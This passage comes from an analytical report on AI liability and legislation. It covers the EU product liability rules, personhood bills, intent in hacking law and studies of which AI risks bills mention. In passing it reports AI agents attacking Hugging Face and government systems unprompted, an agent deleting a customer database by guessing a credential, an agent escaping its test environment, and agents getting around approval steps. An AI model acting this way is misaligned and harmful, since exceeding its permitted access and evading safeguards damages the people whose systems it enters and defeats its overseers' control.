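The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces one from 1985 and treats all software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

A victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers also stay responsible for defects caused by updates under their control or by their failure to supply security updates.

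The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows about the product, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. In the example above, rules like these could raise the share of victims who win from one in four to a level high enough to make the approval step worth buying.

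But only people can claim under the directive, not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. It covers lost data only if nobody used the data professionally. A teenager harmed by a chatbot could have a claim, but PocketOS, its customers and Hugging Face would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law. The Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

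The directive is weak evidence of what European legislators think AI is, because they extended existing liability rules to all software. A spreadsheet program counts as a product under those rules, just as an AI agent does.

### Bills that say AI is not a person

Some state legislators have ruled out the possibility that an AI system could itself bear responsibility. Idaho's 2022 law and Utah's 2024 law deny legal personhood to AI, but neither requires any safeguard. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, and campaigns to give rivers legal rights probably influenced them as much as AI did.

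Ohio's HB 469, introduced in September 2025 by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company. Its liability provisions are more consequential than the marriage ban, which got most of the coverage. They would make the people who own or use a system responsible for harm it causes, and also developers where a defect caused the harm. Owners would also have to properly oversee any system that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety.

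That is a safety duty, but a loose one, because the bill leaves courts to decide what proper oversight is. The bill also holds owners and users responsible first, so it has the same weakness as the tool view when the fault is in the model. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of December.

Companies have occasionally tried the defence that these bills would forbid. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger, without needing a statute on AI personhood. A bill like Ohio's might save time in such a case, but it would seldom change the result. Software companies are unlikely to spend much money opposing its marriage provision, and passing the bill would show voters that the legislature thinks of AI as property.

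### Proving intent when nobody meant to hack

Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under the federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told its agents to attack anybody. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he wouldn't rely on that law for a charge "as the statute exists today".

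Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it, and that after several incidents the next company is at least "knowing". By the time of the hearing, Hawley could cite intrusions or attempted intrusions at several American government departments, the Australian government, companies and universities.

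Kajunju is right that ignorance is no longer a good excuse, but "knowing" is too strong. A railway company knows that its trains will probably hit somebody this year, but we don't say that it knowingly killed that person. Repeated incidents show that a company was aware of a serious risk and went ahead, which is closer to recklessness. Hawley and Murphy's bill addresses a real gap because it would make recklessness enough, at least for operators.

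Ohm told senators that state negligence and product liability claims might already apply, as might laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, OpenAI will have to decide how to comply, probably by setting tighter limits on what its agents can access.

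### Faults that nobody designed

A design-defect claim works well when an engineer chose a bad part. With a trained model, a lawyer may be unable to identify a choice that caused the harmful behaviour, or to show that a different training method would have prevented it.

The lawyer can often avoid having to explain the model's behavior by focusing on the software around it. PocketOS's customers needn't explain why the agent guessed at a credential if they can show that an approval step would have stopped the deletion. Courts may therefore push companies to add permissions and confirmation screens before pushing them to improve training. Those safeguards are useful, but they are also the ones a capable agent is most likely to get around.

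European law is stricter. According to the recitals to the revised directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Most countries allow an exception if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. A developer might have used that exception in 2024 for an agent that broke out of its test environment, but the argument would be hard to make now.

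### Shared control and empty pockets

Agents also make it harder to say whose product failed. Suppose a court found the three companies behind the PocketOS deletion 50%, 30% and 20% responsible for a $1 million loss, and the one responsible for 30% had gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the victims get $700,000. If each is liable for the whole loss, as under the EU directive, the victims can collect the full $1 million from the other two, who then have to settle how to split it. American states differ on which rule they apply.

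Sometimes the intended victim's own safeguards stop an attack. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told the hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided the attacker and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Making AI developers liable would do little to encourage utilities to take such precautions, and might slightly discourage them if they expected someone else to pay.

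Liability is less effective at preventing the largest losses, because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 million has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $2 million would be well worth taking. But the developer can lose at most $500 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and on a narrow calculation it saves money by skipping the precaution. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because it doesn't increase what the company can pay.

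Compulsory insurance would help with losses too large for a developer to pay, since an insurer would want to see the developer's precautions before selling a policy. But no insurer could cover the losses from a pandemic, and compensation would not make up for the harm. This is the best argument for requiring tests or holding back dangerous models before they cause harm. Hawley seems to accept some version of it, since he also wants the Department of Energy to test advanced systems.

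### Whether the word "agent" excuses the company

Ohm rejects the view that old law can't cope, arguing that the common law, which judges build up case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Judges have already applied it to animals, which act by themselves. Traditionally, a dog's owner was liable without fault for a bite if they already knew the dog was dangerous, while a tiger's keeper was liable from the start. Neither rule requires a court to decide what the animal intended. Kajunju's argument about first and later incidents is close to the rule for dogs, and Ohm's strict liability for the worst harms is closer to the rule for tigers.

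Courts adapt slowly, though. Ohm expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clear statute. People harmed while judges work out the rules benefit little from this flexibility.

Another defence of the product view is that the word "agent" is misleading. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like language makes an output look like the system's own judgment, when people chose the system's data, its objectives and where it runs. It recommends that statutes use "decide" only for people and institutions, and name the company responsible for each step. This is good drafting advice, because a law that requires the operator to approve any deletion is easier to enforce than one that tells an AI to act responsibly.

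The argument goes wrong when it treats the agency as mostly an illusion. Brookings says that AI systems don't choose their objectives, but nobody at OpenAI chose the objective of breaking into Hugging Face. A legislator who believed that every goal came from a person might see no need to monitor for goals that didn't. Agent language also doesn't reliably protect companies. Students in the "Dr. AI" experiment gave the company the most blame under both descriptions. At the hearing, Ohm used agent language against OpenAI, saying that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like a criminal indictment. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, including some things the employees were told not to do.

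## What studies of many bills find covered and left out

Colorado's AI Act, SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act are well known partly because they are unusual. American legislators have introduced well over a thousand other AI bills since 2023. Researchers have begun to sort these by subject, wording and risk, and their counts suggest that legislators write far more often about insecure or unreliable systems and synthetic media than about AI that acts by itself.

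### The subjects of 1,804 bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,804 bills that state legislators and members of Congress introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers, from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found the bills by searching for about 50 terms, such as "facial recognition" and "language model". They left out budget bills and bills from Puerto Rico, which are mostly in Spanish. Software sorted the bills into 12 topics based on which words tend to occur together, and the researchers combined these topics into seven subjects. A bill can belong to more than one subject.

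| Subject | State bills | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 45 |
| Task forces | 409 | 122 |
| Consumer protection and rules for AI systems | 288 | 31 |
| Education | 277 | 58 |
| Health | 170 | 19 |
| Law enforcement | 133 | 11 |
| Social media safety | 96 | 10 |

About half of the 240 bills in Congress dealt with task forces, compared with a quarter of the state bills. Such a bill typically assigns a group to study AI and report back, and places no duty on developers or deployers. A legislator can introduce one without a settled idea of how AI causes harm.

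The most common subject of state bills was synthetic content, including election deepfakes and sexual images, which fits the idea of AI as an imitation. Many of the consumer-protection bills call for impact assessments, audits and notices, much as Colorado's 2024 law did. Frontier models and agents did not form a separate subject, although the search terms included "frontier model" and "agentic AI". There were probably too few such bills, or they used much the same words as the others. A Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems, for example, fell under consumer protection.

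Sorting bills by vocabulary also produces some errors. The bills the software ranked as the clearest examples of education legislation include a Texas resolution congratulating a high-school team on winning an agricultural contest. One of the bills it grouped under health concerns clergy visits during public health emergencies. A few such errors hardly matter in a group of 335 bills, but they would in a group of ten.

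### The risks that federal documents mention

Because a bill's subject doesn't show what its drafters feared, other researchers have matched policy documents to a list of 24 risks from *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combined earlier classifications of AI risks. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* for 684 federal documents dating from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency documents from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University.

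A document had "minimal" coverage of a risk if it mentioned the risk briefly and described no measures against it. It had "good" coverage if it described explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Unreliable or inadequate performance | 261 (38%) | 71 |
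| Races between developers or countries | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Devaluation of human work and creativity | 16 (2%) | 0 |
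| Harm from AI systems interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| Mistreatment of AI | 0 | 0 |

The documents mention security weaknesses more than any other risk, but these fit almost any idea of AI, since an attacker can break into a tool, a product or an agent. Only one document in 18 mentions the risk closest to the idea of AI as an agent, which is that it pursues its own goals. Drafters who did mention this risk were about as likely as others to propose something specific. Of the documents that mention it, 26% cover it well, compared with 22% for security.

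Discrimination gets fewer mentions than dangerous capabilities, but a larger share of its mentions (43%) come with detailed measures. Existing law may explain this better than legislators' ideas of AI. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more detail when they match an established regulatory category, and American legislators have been writing discrimination law for decades.

The count ends six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it excludes the Kill Switch Act and the other bills of summer 2026. A new count would probably include more about agents. The range of risks in federal bills had widened before. According to a note from George Washington University (2023), bills in the previous Congress mostly dealt with harms such as discrimination and manipulation, while those introduced in 2023 seemed to acknowledge existential risks too.

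The coding also calls for some caution because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. The pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The table omits "governance failure", which had 267 mentions, because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misapplied that category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to record a risk where a document merely uses governance language. If so, the true figures are lower.

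The table also omits the risk of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which was the main concern of SB 1047. It is unclear whether 112 or 160 documents mention this risk, because the study's appendix swaps its description with that of fraud.

Each document also counts once, whatever its importance. An executive order on AI has the same weight in the totals as a section of a flood-monitoring law that names AI as a possible research topic for National Weather Service fellows.

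### Why a risk may be missing

Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each part of the economy was to each risk. The experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Yet fewer than 30% of the documents that mentioned any given broad group of risks also mentioned finance.

AGORA mostly excludes laws that don't mention AI, so a lack of bills about banks in it doesn't by itself show that Congress has neglected them. A bank that lends unfairly or fails to stop fraud can break existing law whatever software it uses, and a legislator who sees AI as one more tool that banks use could reasonably leave it to those laws. Existing law seems less likely to fill the gap on interacting AI systems, because it is often unclear who should be held responsible when several companies' agents cause harm together.

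Some gaps are deliberate, as when Colorado's legislators chose to concentrate on discrimination. But counting how often documents mention a risk doesn't show whether legislators who left it out had considered and dismissed it or had never heard of it. For instance, no federal document in the study mentions the welfare of AI systems, and the count doesn't explain why.

### What state committees discussed

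Reports by official committees can help with this problem, because they record more of the discussion than a bill does. When *Regulating AI* went to press, 31 states had set up AI committees and 18 had published reports, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. *Regulating AI* compares the risks in these reports with those in the 65 research documents behind the AI risk repository. It treats the research documents as a guide to thinking in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and related fields.

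| Risk | Committee reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

With 18 reports, 5% is a single report. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the committees, because the repository includes the research documents for their classifications of AI risks. Those documents were written to be thorough, whereas a committee was deciding what to recommend to its state.

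Even so, none of the committees' reports mentioned AI that pursues its own goals (last row). Nearly half of the research documents discussed it, so the committees could have learned about the risk. Industry influence is one possible reason for the omission. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. But industry witnesses had told Congress about related dangers in 2023, when Altman suggested testing whether models could copy themselves and escape.

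The committees' remits may explain more. Ten of the 18 reports cited better government services as a motive for the committee's work, and 11 cited economic growth. A committee helping state agencies adopt chatbots will naturally think about errors and bias before machines that resist shutdown. The reports also discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and they mentioned no risks in agriculture.

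Many of the state reports' recommendations were too vague to require a particular safeguard. Several called for risk assessments or human oversight without saying which systems needed them, and Arkansas's report proposed to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". Illinois's task force compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, while the Massachusetts report drew a parallel with the space race. Legislators can learn from these comparisons that AI is important, but not how it causes harm or who should prevent it.

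### Whether a mention amounts to a duty

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that scores a policy on five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The researchers divided these aims into 31 items, such as testing and cybersecurity, and consulted 24 experts on the design. The software splits a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It measures how closely each passage matches the description of each item, and the best match sets the score.

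The researchers built the instrument with 91 policies and tried it on 883 more from AGORA. They also estimated that in 20 policies chosen as models for safety and security, cybersecurity accounted for about 16% of the content, risk assessment and testing for 14%, and incident response for only 7%.

These figures measure how much a policy discusses a safeguard. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the software doesn't distinguish between provisions that promote something, restrict it or grant an exemption from it. A bill that stopped states from requiring safety tests might therefore score as high on testing as a bill that required them.

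The scores also separate the aims poorly. The 20 safety policies averaged 53.3 out of 100 for safety and security, and 54.7 for national security. The researchers take this as evidence that real policies serve several aims at once. That is partly right, since protecting a power station's software serves both aims, but they concede that their method may push scores closer together. The method could help a legislative aide find the relevant passage in a long bill, but it is less suited to working out what the bill's drafter thought AI was.

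Policies mention risks much more often than they impose enforceable duties. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored policies on how firmly they address each category of risk. Only 2% of the scores indicated a provision backed by enforcement, and almost all of those were for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

Most bills also never become law. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) analysed 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the annual defence authorisation acts and apply to national security. The armed services committees lead work on those acts, so their members have probably had more influence on federal AI law than the senators who questioned Altman.

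### A definition that goes round in a circle

A bill that imposes a duty can still fail because of its definitions. Pham and colleagues check for this by drawing a bill's defined terms as a graph. Each term is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every other defined term that its definition uses. If following the arrows from a term leads back to that term, its definition is circular.

Suppose a bill requires companies to log every "autonomous action" and contains two definitions:

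- An *AI agent* is a computer system that takes autonomous actions.
- An *autonomous action* is a step that an AI agent takes without human approval.

The definitions of "AI agent" and "autonomous action" each depend on the other. Suppose a coding program deletes a customer's database without approval, and its owner has kept no log. The owner can argue that the deletion wasn't an autonomous action because the program isn't an AI agent, and that the program isn't an AI agent because it takes no autonomous actions. A regulator can argue the opposite. Both positions fit both definitions, so the text doesn't determine whether the owner broke the law.

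The drafter can fix this by defining an autonomous action as "a step that a computer system takes without human approval", which removes the arrow between "autonomous action" and "agent". The deletion then counts as an autonomous action, so the program is an AI agent and the owner should have kept a log. But the new wording also covers a digital thermostat, and the graph wouldn't reveal that problem because it shows only loops.

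Some existing statutes contain circular definitions. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a "consumer report" comes from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that assembles information in order to supply consumer reports. Data brokers have used these definitions to argue that some of the Act's requirements don't apply to them.

The graph also shows which definitions matter most. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill, defines 60 terms, and 26 of the definitions use "covered data". A lobbyist who got an exception added to the definition of "covered data" could weaken much of the bill.

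### Whose ideas a copied bill contains

Pham and colleagues also searched their 1,804 bills for text from three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. Workday, which sells human resources software, reportedly developed another. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). They counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a template.

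| Source of the template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total, so wholesale copying from these three templates was rare. But the test misses short borrowings, which matter more for ideas of AI because a definition of AI is often a single sentence. Colorado's 2024 Act and the EU AI Act both closely follow the OECD's definition, and a ten-sentence test wouldn't detect that.

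A bill's similarity to a template doesn't show which was copied from the other. The Lawyers' Committee published its template in December 2023, yet four bills introduced that year resemble it. The committee may have borrowed from those bills. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so it's also possible that sponsors revised the bills after the template came out. The researchers raise the same doubt about the Workday text.

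When a legislator started from a template, the bill may express the original drafter's idea of AI rather than the legislator's. Oklahoma's HB 3835 of 2024, which covers developers, deployers and algorithmic discrimination, is highly similar to the Workday text, so it may reflect how that software company wanted legislators to picture AI.

A sponsor's choice of a civil rights group's template over a software company's reveals something about their views, but it may reflect whom they trust more than what they think AI is. The changes a sponsor makes to the template are better evidence. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which Senator Ed Markey introduced and the ACLU endorsed, follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence but omits its section on data security. Markey may have thought that data security belonged in another bill, or a colleague may have asked for the cut.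 A committee member could learn whether a clause reflects the sponsor's own thinking by asking the sponsor to explain it, since a sponsor who can defend it without notes has probably made the idea their own.
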